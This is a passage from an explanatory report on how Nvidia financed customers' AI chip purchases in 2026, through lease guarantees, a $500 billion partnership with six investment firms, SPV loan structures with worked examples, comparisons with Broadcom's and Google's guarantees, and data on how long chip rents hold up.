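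The remark also leaves out the case in which Nvidia has to pay. If there were no customers at all, Nvidia would pay the neocloud $960 million over six years, nearly the full $1 billion price of the equipment. Nvidia's gross margin was 75% that quarter, so the equipment had cost it about $250 million to make. Nvidia would lose about $210 million overall, and it would have had the use of the machines. A bank that lent $960 million and got nothing back would lose all of it. Nvidia can therefore afford risks that a lender would refuse, at least while its margins are so high.

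This calculation assumes that Nvidia would not otherwise have sold the equipment. But in 2026 it probably could have sold the same chips to a hyperscaler without guaranteeing anything, because Kress expected supply to limit sales until at least January 2028. The guarantees make more sense as a way to keep many customers in business in the years after that, especially since the hyperscalers are designing their own chips.

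Nvidia had already agreed to spend $29 billion on cloud services, mainly to develop its own AI models and software for self-driving vehicles, and it could use some of the neoclouds' spare capacity instead. But it warned investors that it might not be able to use or resell everything it had promised to buy.

Kress also said "We're not making loans" and that independent lenders judged each deal on its merits. The lenders do provide the cash and can reject a project, but Nvidia's backing gives them less reason to check whether it will attract customers. Nvidia bears most of that risk, so the arrangement is a form of vendor financing even though Nvidia lends nothing.

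### The July 2026 talks with OpenAI

In July, Nvidia was discussing much larger commitments with OpenAI. SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, was developing a 10-gigawatt data-centre campus in Ohio at a cost of about $500 billion. Bloomberg reported that Nvidia was in talks to guarantee as much as $250 billion to help OpenAI lease capacity there. Brush and colleagues wrote in August that Nvidia had also been discussing how to finance $350 billion of OpenAI's chip purchases for the campus. The sources asked not to be named because the talks were private.

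The guarantee under discussion was about 70 times as large as all of Nvidia's existing lease guarantees combined. It also exceeded Nvidia's shareholders' equity (its assets minus its debts), which was $229 billion at the end of July. Nvidia would not have expected to pay close to the full amount, and any payments would probably have been spread over many years. At $40 billion a gigawatt, the $350 billion would have bought nearly nine gigawatts of equipment.

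After the reports, the price of insuring Nvidia's debt against default for five years rose from 40 to 82 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), and Nvidia's market value fell by $250 billion, according to a note by Bill Birmingham of Rex Financial (quoted in Gerut (2026), *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*). Insuring $10 million of the debt went from $40,000 to $82,000 a year. That was still cheap, but the price had doubled because of a deal that Nvidia had not signed. In August Nvidia settled on a guarantee capped at $105 billion for part of the campus.

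### Why Nvidia wanted outside capital

Nvidia's operations brought in $74.4 billion in the six months to July, and in June it borrowed another $25 billion through bonds, paying about 5% on the ten-year ones. It put $42.4 billion into shares in other companies, $39.0 billion into buying back its own shares, and $6.3 billion into dividends, a total of $87.7 billion. It could have funded more of its customers' purchases by buying back fewer shares, although it had told shareholders to expect at least half of its free cash flow.

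Nvidia had also given certain investment-grade customers longer to pay for large orders, between 90 days and a year. The amount customers owed Nvidia rose 64% in six months, from $38.5 billion to $63.1 billion, while quarterly revenue grew 41%.

A stronger reason was Nvidia's commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity, which rose from $119 billion to $279 billion between April and July. Of the $279 billion, $92 billion was due by the end of January 2027. Nvidia needed customers who could pay for the products it would make with this supply. It told investors that the labs' and neoclouds' weak credit could slow its growth.

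The sums were also becoming too large for one company to guarantee. According to Patrizio, SemiAnalysis expected the AI industry to invest about $11.1 trillion between 2024 and 2029 and to owe $7 trillion by the end of the decade. Even if the debt reached only half that amount, Nvidia's $36 billion of capacity commitments could support only a very small part of it.

Nvidia was also poorly suited to hold much more of this risk. If demand for AI computing fell, Nvidia would lose sales and its stakes in AI companies would lose value at the same time as neoclouds asked it to pay for their empty data centres. An insurer or pension fund with a small part of its money in AI loans could absorb the same losses more easily. Nvidia had some experience with such investors, having supported a data-centre partnership that BlackRock, Microsoft and the Emirati investment firm MGX had formed about two years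 earlier.

Outside investors could supply the cash, but lenders had so far given their best terms when a strong company backed the borrower. Nvidia still had the most to gain from providing that backing.

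## 10 August 2026: what Nvidia and the six firms agreed

Nvidia asked six of the world's largest investment firms to raise money for its customers. Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, announced the plan in an interview with CNBC (2026), alongside senior people from all six firms. He said Nvidia had approached no other firms and all six had agreed. The firms gave up little by agreeing, because the agreements they signed were preliminary.

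### What the firms signed

Nvidia signed a separate memorandum of understanding with each firm. Paul, Weiss, the law firm advising Apollo, describes Apollo's platform as one of six partnerships, so there is no consortium with a shared $500 billion fund. The firms can compete for the same borrower or share a loan that is too large for one firm.

A memorandum of understanding, like the letter of intent that Nvidia signed with OpenAI, usually leaves the parties free to walk away from the main deal. It may still bind them on side matters such as confidentiality, and some memorandums oblige the parties to negotiate in good faith. Courts decide what is binding from the wording of a memorandum rather than its title. Nvidia and the firms did not publish theirs, but Nvidia's joint press release (2026) ends with the statement that the partnerships "remain subject to execution of the final agreements".

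Before a memorandum can lead to a purchase of chips, Nvidia and the firm have to sign a final agreement on how the platform will work. The $100 billion OpenAI deal failed at this stage. The firm then has to persuade investors to put money in, and find a customer whose project it likes and who will accept its price. Since the firms keep the right to judge each project, one could sign a final agreement and still turn down every borrower.

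Nvidia's 26 August results announcement (2026) still described the partnerships as "subject to definitive agreements", but Kress told investors on the same day's earnings call that the platforms "will raise over $500 billion".

### What the $500 billion means

Nvidia said in a blog post, *NVIDIA AI Factory Compute Is Becoming an Investable Asset Class*, that the $500 billion is the total the six platforms "are designed to mobilize over time". Nvidia added that the money is not a single fund, a commitment to one customer or Nvidia's own revenue.

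How much of the $500 billion would become Nvidia's revenue depends on whether the platforms pay for whole data centres or only for equipment. Huang told CNBC that a gigawatt of data centre costs a total of $50 billion to $60 billion, and by Kress's figure up to $40 billion of that goes to Nvidia. If the platforms paid for whole data centres at $60 billion a gigawatt, $500 billion would build about 8 gigawatts, and Nvidia could receive about $330 billion. If they paid only for equipment, the same money would equip 12.5 gigawatts, and Nvidia could receive nearly all of it. OpenAI's existing and planned commitments alone come to about 12 gigawatts.

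The phrase "over time" matters just as much, because the annual amount depends on the period. The platforms would supply $250 billion a year over two years, more than twice Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 2026, or $50 billion a year over ten years, less than half of that quarter's revenue.

The firms regard $500 billion as a beginning. Larry Fink, BlackRock's chief executive, said on CNBC that the United States alone would need more than 70 gigawatts. At Huang's prices, that would cost at least $3.5 trillion, seven times the platforms' target. BlackRock earns fees for investing such money, so Fink was partly promoting its services.

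### Who could borrow

The press release lists three types of customer: "leading frontier AI labs, enterprises and AI clouds". The blog post instead refers to "qualified" labs, enterprises and clouds, without explaining what would qualify them. Neither list mentions hyperscalers, which can borrow cheaply without help.

In practice, AI labs may get priority. When CNBC's Becky Quick asked which customers would have access, Huang answered "AI labs", then added AI start-ups. Two weeks later, Kress presented the platforms as support for the leading labs. Brush and colleagues reported that executives had indicated the money would go to Nvidia's largest customers.

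The mix of borrowers affects how easily the firms can raise the money. Jon Gray, Blackstone's president, said investors had limited how much they would lend to any one hyperscaler or AI lab. Apollo's president, Jim Zelter, argued that a wider range of borrowers would ease their worry about concentration. A platform that lent to fifty neoclouds, manufacturers and start-ups would spread its risk, although all fifty would suffer if demand for AI fell. A platform that lent mostly to OpenAI and two or three other labs would run into the limits Gray described, unless investors were willing to rely on the chips' value instead of the borrower's credit.

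Nvidia would keep some influence over who gets the money. Each firm will choose projects case by case and send "allocation requests" to Nvidia, according to Axios' *Nvidia's AI revolution will be securitized* (2026). These are presumably requests for scarce equipment, Nvidia's financial support, or both. Huang also said the systems would follow a specified design so that another operator could take them over if a customer failed. That helps the lenders, but a customer who wanted to mix in many chips from another company would probably have to borrow elsewhere.

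### What "independently underwrite" means

Underwriting a loan means examining its risks and deciding whether to make it, and on what terms. According to Nvidia's blog post, the firms will make their own assessments of the customer, demand, utilisation, cash flow and residual value.

In a hypothetical example, a neocloud has 10,000 chips and charges $3 an hour for each. Its utilisation, the share of hours the chips are rented, is 80%, so they bring in $210 million a year. Running costs take $50 million and loan payments $130 million, which leaves $30 million. If utilisation drops to 60%, revenue falls to $158 million and the neocloud is $22 million short. The lender therefore has to estimate how many customers will want the chips in each year of the loan, whether they will be able to pay, and what the chips would sell for if the neocloud failed.

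The law firm BCLP asks whether compute can support "durable, transferable cash flows through technology cycles". That would require the neocloud to keep earning income after it loses its first customers and better chips arrive.

The underwriting is independent only if the firm is willing to refuse loans. It has good reason to refuse bad ones, because losses would damage its reputation and make it harder to raise the next fund. But it also earns fees on the money it invests, and if it rejected too many of Nvidia's customers, it might see fewer of them. In some deals, Nvidia may also cover part of any fall in the equipment's value, which gives the firm less reason to worry about that risk. A firm's approval is better evidence that a loan is sound when its own insurance company will hold the loan than when it collects a fee and sells the loan on.

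### The six firms

Apollo has the most obviously relevant experience, because it led the lending for the Nvidia chips that the Valor fund leases to xAI. It manages about $1.05 trillion and owns Athene, which sells retirement savings products. Athene pays savers back over decades, so it can hold loans for years without needing to sell them. According to Fintool, Apollo's funds have invested more than $40 billion in computing capacity, digital platforms and renewable energy since 2022.

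KKR also owns an insurer, Global Atlantic. Nvidia was already a founding investor in KKR's Helix Digital Infrastructure, which plans to build everything from power supply to computing capacity. KKR could therefore own data centres and lend against the chips inside them. Waldemar Szlezak, KKR's head of digital infrastructure, told Axios that the firm had been talking to Nvidia for over a year but that this version of the partnership had "really picked up steam over the last month or so".

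That month was roughly July, when news of the OpenAI talks doubled the cost of insuring Nvidia's debt. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that Nvidia was in a hurry to show it could raise money from outside investors. Huang denied that protecting Nvidia's balance sheet was the reason, and said that investors had begun to see computing equipment as infrastructure.

Blackstone, which manages over $1.3 trillion, helped lead CoreWeave's first chip-backed loan in 2023. It is also a large data-centre landlord. It bought the American operator QTS in 2021 and led the purchase of AirTrunk, an Australian operator, in 2024. Gray expects private investors to pay for the first few years, when a data centre is under construction and earns nothing, and public markets to take over much of the debt once tenants are paying rent. He pointed to CoreWeave, whose borrowing costs had fallen a long way since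 Blackstone first lent to it.

Brookfield builds and owns power plants, among other assets, so its role would probably go beyond lending. *Brookfield, Nvidia, KIA Launch $100 Billion AI Infrastructure Program* (Kumaresan, 2026) described Brookfield's earlier plan to invest up to $100 billion in AI infrastructure with Nvidia and the Kuwait Investment Authority. Brookfield was also launching a cloud company, Radiant, to run on Nvidia equipment.

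A week before the August announcement, Brookfield and Nvidia agreed a deal in South Korea that Bruce Flatt, Brookfield's chief executive, wants to repeat around the world. Flatt told CNBC that Brookfield was putting in $9 billion and Nvidia $1 billion, for compute for the internet company NAVER to use. Nvidia's $1 billion would not count as third-party capital, so the six firms would need about 55 contributions of $9 billion to reach $500 billion.

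BlackRock mainly invests for clients, including pension funds. Fink said it would raise money for the platforms privately and through public markets, and hoped to attract savers who keep cash in money-market funds or own too many shares. BlackRock was already linked to Nvidia through the AI Infrastructure Partnership, the data-centre investment group it formed with Microsoft and MGX.

Goldman Sachs is the only bank of the six. According to Brush and colleagues, it hopes to be the lead bookrunner on public bond sales, collecting investors' orders, helping to set the price and deciding how much each investor gets. It would earn fees for this even if it held none of the bonds. Its asset-management arm, which oversees more than $4 trillion, could also buy some of the debt for clients. The press release mentions no earlier joint venture between Goldman and Nvidia. David Solomon, Goldman's chief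 executive, said that Huang had approached the bank with the idea.

### What the companies did not disclose

Nvidia gave no financial terms, no commitments by individual firms and no timetable, as Babu and Binnie noted in *Nvidia partners with Wall Street giants to raise $500 billion*. The table shows what was public by the end of August.

| | Publicly known |
|---|---|
| Each firm's share of the $500 billion | Nothing |
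| Timetable | "Over time", with the first deals expected within months, according to Bloomberg's unnamed source |
| Interest rates | "Attractive" |
| Borrowers | Three types of customer, but no names |
| Debt or equity | Mainly debt, with no figures |
| Which deals count towards the total | Some that were already in progress |

If the six firms split the $500 billion equally, each would have to raise about $83 billion, or 8% of the assets Apollo manages. Few investors would put that much into one kind of equipment, so the firms would have to bring in new clients or sell much of the debt to others.

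### How much of the money is new

On CNBC, Quick asked Fink whether the money was new, or money that BlackRock would have put into AI anyway. Fink replied that BlackRock had "some capital now" and would be raising "quite a bit more". His reply doesn't establish whether the money is new to AI, because a pension fund might give BlackRock $1 billion for the new platform that it would otherwise have given to another AI fund.

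Some of the $500 billion would have arrived without the August announcement. Brush and colleagues reported that executives had indicated many deals already under way would count towards the total, and Zelter and Solomon both said on CNBC that there was "plenty in the hopper". Apollo and Blackstone had been lending against Nvidia's chips before the platforms existed, and had good reason to continue.

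The total could also count the same equipment twice. Suppose a platform lends $10 billion for chips and, two years later, sells bonds to repay that loan, as Gray expects to happen often. The platform has then raised $20 billion for only $10 billion of equipment. Nvidia has not said how it would count this.

Some of the money might otherwise have gone to Nvidia's rivals. Apollo and Blackstone are also financing a $35 billion expansion of Anthropic's computing capacity with chips from Broadcom, according to Reuters' *Private credit roundup* (2026). Tom Curcuruto, an analyst at Bank of America, estimated that Broadcom's financing vehicle could owe $370 billion by mid-2029. If insurers and pension funds limit their total lending against AI chips, the two programmes will compete for the same money. A loan that moved from Broadcom's programme to Nvidia's would give Nvidia new financing without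 increasing total investment in AI.

Because of Nvidia's supply shortage, even entirely new money might not sell more chips before 2028. Until then, a lab that gets a loan will largely be taking chips that another customer would have bought. The platforms may also help Nvidia charge more for its equipment, but they can do little to increase the supply.

After that, cheaper credit could increase sales as a price cut would. A customer that borrows $1 billion for five years pays about $257 million a year at 9% interest and $244 million at 7%. The saving equals a 5% discount on the equipment, but Nvidia still receives the full price. Felix Wang of the research firm Hedgeye told Bloomberg that the plan had in effect made Nvidia's product cheaper but also made future demand more sensitive to credit conditions.

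Investors reacted as if the plan would help the financiers more than Nvidia. Shares in KKR, Apollo and Blackstone rose, Nvidia was flat, and Broadcom, Alphabet and Amazon fell, according to Axios' *Nvidia's plan for Wall Street could add fresh fuel — and risk* (2026). Share prices move for many reasons, but these moves roughly fit a plan that would bring the financiers more fees and help smaller customers compete for chips that Nvidia could have sold anyway.

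The money most likely to be new would come from investors who have already lent as much as they want to the big technology companies, and who would lend against chips regardless of who rents them. CoreWeave's August loan suggests that some lenders will partly do this, since its contracts end two years before the debt does. But they charged about 9%, which is not the "attractive" rate Nvidia has promised its customers.

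## How a platform could finance a cluster of chips

In August a person familiar with the plans described a typical platform deal to Brush and colleagues. A special-purpose vehicle (SPV) would borrow up to tens of billions of dollars at a time through private loans or bond sales. It would own the compute, lease it to one of Nvidia's customers and pledge it as collateral. The Valor fund had already done much the same for xAI with Apollo's money, and another SPV was doing so for Anthropic with Google's chips. Those two deals help fill in details that Nvidia and the six firms have not published.

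### From the order to the last repayment

Suppose an AI lab wants $10 billion of Nvidia equipment. One of the six firms examines the lab's finances and agrees a lease with it. The firm then sets up an SPV, which raises equity from investors and debt from lenders. A private loan may have only a handful of lenders, who can change the terms quickly if deliveries are late. Bonds can raise very large sums because they reach many more investors, but getting thousands of bondholders to agree to changes is harder.

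The SPV buys the equipment, so Nvidia is paid at the start instead of waiting for the lab's rent. The lenders can release the loan gradually. In the deal for Anthropic, they are releasing it in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). If the customer failed halfway through, the lenders would have only about half of the loan at risk, secured by working equipment.

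The lab, or a neocloud working for it, provides the building and the power under separate contracts. The lab starts paying rent once the machines are running. As in the aircraft example, the rent goes to the lenders first and the owners keep what remains. In the first Valor deal, the investors receive cash every quarter, according to InforCapital. When the lease ends, the lab can renew it, buy the equipment or hand it back, and the SPV uses the proceeds to repay any remaining debt.

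Nvidia may also hope to earn a share of the rent from some of the equipment, since the headings of its joint press release (2026) include "Long-duration Usage-linked Revenue." Lenders would presumably insist on being paid first, because Nvidia's share would otherwise reduce the money available for the debt.

If the lab fails during the lease, the SPV can look for another tenant, and Nvidia's standard designs should make the search easier. Bloomberg's source called the compute "liquid" and said the financing could move to a different user. The chips also wouldn't have to move, as an aircraft might when leased to a new airline, because the next tenant can use them over a network. But the new tenant will pay the market rent at that time, which may be much less than the lab had promised and too little to repay the loan.

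BCLP advises lenders to ask whether repayment really depends on the project's cash flow, the lease payments, the residual value or a company's support. Repayment usually depends on a mixture of these.

### An example in which the customer pays

The figures in this example are invented. An SPV buys $10 billion of equipment with $8 billion of debt at 7% interest and $2 billion of equity. A lab leases the equipment for five years at $2.2 billion a year, paid at the end of each year, and also covers the running costs. The SPV will still owe $2 billion when the lease ends, and it expects to sell the chips for $2.5 billion.

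These terms are fairly close to those of Valor's second lease, in which the debt costs 7.375% and the yearly rent averages about 25% of the equipment's price, compared with 22% here. The main difference is that Valor borrowed 65% of the price, while this SPV borrows 80%.

To find the yearly loan payment, the lenders compare sums of money received at different times. At 7% interest, $1 that arrives in a year is worth 1 ÷ 1.07, or about 93 cents, today. This is its present value. The present value of all the payments must equal the $8 billion loan. If P is the yearly payment in billions of dollars, then:

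8 = P × (1 − 1.07⁻⁵) ÷ 0.07 + 2 ÷ 1.07⁵

The first part is the present value of five equal payments, which comes to 4.10 × P. The second is the present value of the final $2 billion, which comes to 1.43. So:

P = (8 − 1.43) ÷ 4.10 = 1.60

The SPV pays its lenders about $1.60 billion a year. The table shows how the debt falls, in billions of dollars.

| Year | Owed at start | Interest | Debt repaid | Owed at end |
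|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.00 | 0.56 | 1.04 | 6.96 |
| 2 | 6.96 | 0.49 | 1.12 | 5.84 |
| 3 | 5.84 | 0.41 | 1.19 | 4.65 |
| 4 | 4.65 | 0.33 | 1.28 | 3.37 |
| 5 | 3.37 | 0.24 | 1.37 | 2.00 |

In present value, the lenders depend on the rent to repay $6.57 billion of the loan (82%) and on the sale of the chips to repay the other $1.43 billion (18%).

The owners receive the remaining $0.60 billion of rent each year. If the chips sell for $2.5 billion, the owners also get the $0.5 billion left after the SPV repays the debt, for a return of about 20% a year before tax and fees. If the chips are worthless, the owners still earn about 15% a year, while the lenders lose the $2 billion they are still owed.

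Equity is supposed to take the first losses, but here the owners have withdrawn $3 billion before anyone finds out what the chips are worth. The lenders could prevent this by making the SPV keep some of the rent in reserve or repay the debt faster. They could also ask someone else to guarantee the chips' residual value.

### "Up to 25% of an opportunity"

In its August blog post, Nvidia said it might in some cases provide residual-value support "for up to 25% of an opportunity", deciding project by project. Cobalt Intelligence's *Nvidia offers 25% residual support in AI finance push* points out that Nvidia did not promise this support for every deal or say that the 25% refers to the amount borrowed. "Opportunity" has no standard meaning in lending, so the table applies four possible readings to the example, assuming that the site costs another $5 billion. In the first three rows, Nvidia could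 owe the full amount only if it had guaranteed a residual value at least that high.

| Nvidia covers up to 25% of | The most Nvidia could owe |
|---|---|
| The debt | $2 billion |
| The price of the equipment | $2.5 billion |
| The price of the equipment and the site | $3.75 billion |
| Any shortfall from the guaranteed value | $0.5 billion, if the guaranteed value is $2 billion |

The guaranteed value can matter more than the percentage. If Nvidia guarantees that the chips will be worth $2 billion and they sell for $1 billion, the shortfall is $1 billion. Nvidia pays all of it under any of the first three readings, and $250 million under the fourth. If Nvidia guarantees $4 billion for the same sale price, the shortfall is $3 billion, and Nvidia pays $2 billion, $2.5 billion or $3 billion under the first three readings. Some of that money goes to the owners. Nvidia did not publish any guaranteed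 values.

The 25% might also be the guaranteed value itself. Nvidia would then be promising that equipment bought for $10 billion would be worth at least $2.5 billion after five years. How generous that promise is depends on how long AI chips keep their value.

It is also unclear when Nvidia would pay. A residual-value guarantee normally applies when a lease ends, as Meta's does at its Hyperion campus. But Broadcom, which helps Google design its AI chips, uses the term "residual value support" for a promise that takes effect when a customer stops paying. Nvidia described its support as "residual-value based", which could mean either arrangement.

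Nvidia is in some ways a better guarantor of chip values than an insurer would be, because it can keep old chips useful by improving their software and can use or resell chips that come back. A guarantee gives it another reason to do both. It would probably not delay a much better chip to protect the resale value of old ones, since new chips bring in far more money than the guarantees could cost.

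### When the customer stops paying

Suppose the lab in the example fails after making two yearly payments, and the SPV recovers nothing from it. The SPV still owes $5.84 billion. It immediately finds another tenant, but the new rent is only $1.2 billion a year for the remaining three years, and the chips then sell for $1 billion. At 7%, the present value of this income at the time of the default, in billions of dollars, is:

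1.2 × (1 − 1.07⁻³) ÷ 0.07 + 1 ÷ 1.07³ = 3.15 + 0.82 = 3.97

The lenders are short by 5.84 − 3.97 = $1.87 billion, or about a third of what the SPV owed them.

Now suppose Nvidia had guaranteed that the chips would be worth $2 billion at the end of the original lease. Nvidia pays the $1 billion difference, but not until three years after the default, so the payment is worth 1 ÷ 1.07³ = $0.82 billion to the lenders. They still lose about $1.06 billion.

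All of that remaining loss comes from the lower rent. The SPV owes its lenders $1.60 billion a year, and the new tenant pays $0.40 billion less. Using the unrounded loan payment of 1.603, the present value of three years of missing money is:

(1.603 − 1.2) × (1 − 1.07⁻³) ÷ 0.07 = 1.06

The guarantee covers the whole loss on the chips' final value but none of the lost rent. If the lab had paid its rent for all five years and the chips had then sold for $1 billion, Nvidia's payment would have arrived when the last $2 billion was due, and the lenders would have lost nothing.

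A reserve would help in more situations. By the time the lab failed, the owners had received $1.19 billion. If the SPV had kept that money, the lenders' shortfall would have been about $0.68 billion even without Nvidia's help. But the owners would have waited longer for their profits and would probably have wanted higher rent in return.

The losses also depend on how quickly the SPV finds a new tenant. The next table changes only that assumption, keeping the new rent at $1.2 billion a year and the chips' final sale price at $1 billion. It shows the lenders' losses in billions of dollars at the time of the default.

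| Nvidia's support | New tenant at once | New tenant after a year | No new tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.87 | 3.00 | 5.02 |
| Guarantees a $2 billion value when the lease ends | 1.06 | 2.18 | 4.21 |
| Pays up to $2 billion at the time of default | 0 | 1.00 | 3.02 |

A year without a tenant costs the lenders another $1.12 billion. The guarantee of the final value is worth $0.82 billion in all three columns because it does not depend on the rent. A promise with the same $2 billion limit would be worth more than twice as much if the lenders could use it when the customer defaulted. In this example, the timing of the guarantee matters more than whether the 25% refers to the debt or the equipment.

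If Nvidia paid at the time of default, it and the lenders would have to agree on what the chips were worth. They could sell the chips to find out, but a quick sale might fetch a poor price, and Nvidia would have to cover more of the loss. Nvidia would probably prefer to find a new tenant first.

A lender worried about the rent could ask for something closer to the revenue guarantees that Nvidia gives some neoclouds. If Nvidia guaranteed both a rent of $1.6 billion a year and a final value of $2 billion, it would cover nearly all of the lenders' risk. The 25% would then account for only a small part of its support.

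### Broadcom's guarantee for Google's chips

Nvidia called its residual-value support "substantially lower" than the support in other compute financings but did not name any. The most obvious comparison is with Broadcom's support for Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), AI chips that compete with Nvidia's.

In June 2026 Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone launched the AI XPV Platform. Broadcom's launch announcement (2026) described a plan to support more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity by the end of 2028 for labs including Anthropic and OpenAI. The first deal was for more than one gigawatt. An SPV is buying TPUs and leasing them to Anthropic for five years, and it has arranged to borrow $34.5 billion in three parts, or tranches:

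| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Covered by Broadcom |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury bonds | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the equipment sold. The money from a sale goes first to the A1 and A2 lenders, and the B lenders get only what is left. If the sale does not repay the A1 and A2 lenders in full, Broadcom must cover the shortfall, according to Quartz (2026).

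Suppose that Anthropic defaults when the SPV owes $20 billion to the A lenders and $4 billion to the B lenders. If the equipment sells for $15 billion, Broadcom pays the A lenders the missing $5 billion and the B lenders lose everything. If it sells for $22 billion, Broadcom pays nothing and the B lenders lose half their money.

Broadcom's quarterly report (2026) puts its maximum exposure at $29 billion. The exposure rises as the equipment arrives and falls as Anthropic pays its rent. The maximum is slightly less than the $30 billion of A1 and A2 debt, probably because Anthropic will have started paying before the last equipment is delivered.

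The SPV has only about $800 million of equity, according to reports cited in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors. That is just over 2% of the total funding, compared with 20% in the example above. Broadcom's guarantee gives lenders much of the protection that equity would otherwise provide, and the B lenders absorb most of the losses that come before the guarantee. According to the newsletter, none of the companies' filings gives a resale value for the chips. The $29 billion is therefore a ceiling, and outsiders cannot work out how much of it Broadcom would recover by selling or re-leasing the equipment.

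The interest rates give some idea of what the guarantee is worth. The A2 and B lenders depend on the same customer and the same chips, but the B lenders earn 2.75 percentage points more. On $24 billion, that comes to $660 million a year. Epoch AI treats this gap as an upper limit on the guarantee's value, because the A2 lenders are also repaid first and would have accepted a somewhat lower rate even without the guarantee.

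Epoch AI takes the B tranche as evidence that investors will lend against Anthropic's rent and the chips without a supplier's help, and concludes that a lack of finance is unlikely to hold back the leading labs soon. The tranche is limited evidence, because it is only 13% of the debt and nobody has shown that investors would have lent the other $30 billion at 8.5% without Broadcom.

Broadcom has since repeated the approach on a larger scale. On 26 October Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley (2026) announced a $63 billion financing for another SPV, which will buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. The three banks are arranging the first-lien debt, which has the first claim on the equipment, and Blackstone has committed to the second-lien debt. Broadcom is providing residual-value support equal to the full first-lien debt.

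These are large promises for Broadcom. Its operating profit was $10.8 billion in the quarter to 3 May 2026, so the $29 billion from the first deal alone equals about eight months of profit. Campbell and Pau of the technology news site The Information called the June guarantee a bigger gamble than Nvidia's similar deals, because Broadcom has less money to fall back on.

### Google's support for data-centre rent

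Google also supports the data centres that will house Anthropic's TPUs. Epoch AI identified five projects that had borrowed a total of $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. The cloud company Fluidstack leases the buildings and provides the capacity to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent.

TeraWulf is using $3.2 billion of debt to construct the buildings at one of the sites, Lake Mariner, and Fluidstack has agreed to rent them for ten years. If Fluidstack defaults, Google can either pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a payment that goes towards the debt. In return, Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares, much like the warrants that neoclouds gave Nvidia for guaranteeing their leases.

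The lenders at Lake Mariner still charge 7.75%, two percentage points more than the A2 lenders in the TPU deal. Epoch AI suggests they are worried about construction delays and the limits of Google's promise, which takes effect only when the lease on each building begins and so gives them little protection during construction.

### Whether Nvidia's share is lower

Nvidia's description is fair if its support stays within 25% of the debt or the equipment price. Broadcom could owe as much as 84% of the debt in its June deal.

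| Arrangement | What the supporter covers | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's platforms | Residual value, in some deals | "Up to 25%" |
| Broadcom, June 2026 | What the A1 and A2 lenders are owed after a default and sale | $29 billion of $34.5 billion |
| Broadcom, October 2026 | Residual value | An amount equal to all the first-lien debt |
| Google at Lake Mariner | Missed rent or a payment towards the debt | Part of the lenders' losses |

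In the worked example, the lenders would have lost nothing under a guarantee of the whole debt. The guarantor would have paid $1.87 billion if the SPV found a new tenant immediately, and $5.02 billion if it never found one. In either case, Nvidia would have paid $1 billion three years later under its guarantee of the final value.

But the limit applies only to one form of support on one set of deals. About a week after announcing the platforms, Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for data centres in Ohio that OpenAI will use. According to *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026), the guarantee covers the data centres' value rather than OpenAI's rent.

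Lower support also raises costs for Nvidia's customers, because lenders who carry more of the risk will want more interest or more equity. The two fixed rates in Broadcom's June deal, 5.75% and 8.5%, give a rough upper limit on the extra interest. The SPV in the example would pay its lenders $1.53 billion a year at the lower rate and $1.69 billion at the higher one. Discounted at the example's 7% interest rate, the difference over five years has a present value of about $0.67 billion, or nearly 7% of the equipment's price. Nvidia could make up for that by charging 7% less or by selling chips that are at least that much better value, and it may prefer either option to guaranteeing most of its customers' debt.

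## How long AI chips keep their value

The lenders in the worked example were counting on five-year-old chips to sell for a fifth of their original price. They had little history to check that against, because Nvidia's data-centre sales began to grow rapidly only in 2023, and most of the AI chips it has sold are less than four years old.

The life of a chip that matters most to a lender is its earning life, which lasts as long as customers will pay more to use the chip than it costs to run. A buyer of used chips is paying for whatever earning life remains. A chip also has a physical life, which lasts until it breaks, and an accounting life, the period over which its owner spreads the cost when calculating profit.

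Meta reported in 2024 that it had used 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 54 days to train its Llama 3 model, and that faulty chips or chip memory had interrupted the work 220 times. That is about nine faults a year for every 100 chips, though a fault does not always mean that a chip needs replacing. At that rate, most of a cluster could still be working after five years, but it is harder to predict what anyone would pay to use it.

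### Chip rents from 2024 to 2026

Nvidia argued in an August blog post that its chips last. The A100, introduced in 2020, was still in commercial use, and customers were signing multi-year commitments that Nvidia expected to extend the chip's economic life towards ten years. Rents were also rising. A one-year contract for an H100, the A100's successor, cost about $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. The newer Blackwell-generation B200 rented for about $5.30 to $7.05 an hour. Nvidia also argued that its software keeps making old chips more productive, and that another customer can always take over old chips because so many companies use its designs.

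The one-year rents come from *The Great GPU Shortage*, for which SemiAnalysis surveyed more than 100 buyers and sellers. Nvidia measured the rise from $1.70, which SemiAnalysis described as a low. The next table gives a longer record for the H100, adding figures from Crosley's *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (2025) and EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

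| Date | H100 rent per hour | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $3.06 | Index from the data firm Silicon Data |
| June 2025 | $2.36 | The same index |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contracts |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contracts |
| October 2026 | $2.74 | Completed deals with neoclouds |
| October 2026 | $3.53 | Median advertised price |

Only prices of the same type are safe to compare. Silicon Data's index fell 23% in nine months, and prices for one-year contracts later rose 38% in five months. Crosley also reported a much larger fall, from $8 an hour in late 2024 to about $3 a year later. But the index was already close to $3 in September 2024, so $8 was probably what the most expensive providers charged rather than what most customers paid.

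H100 rents recovered, although SemiAnalysis wrote that most observers had expected them to drop as Blackwell chips arrived. AI agents and freely available models increased demand, while a jump in memory prices made new servers so expensive that some operators put off buying them. Customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier, and some were committing until 2028, when the oldest H100s will be about six years old. SemiAnalysis sells price data and advises lenders, so it gains if this market grows, but a renewal at the full original rate is strong evidence that a chip still generates income.

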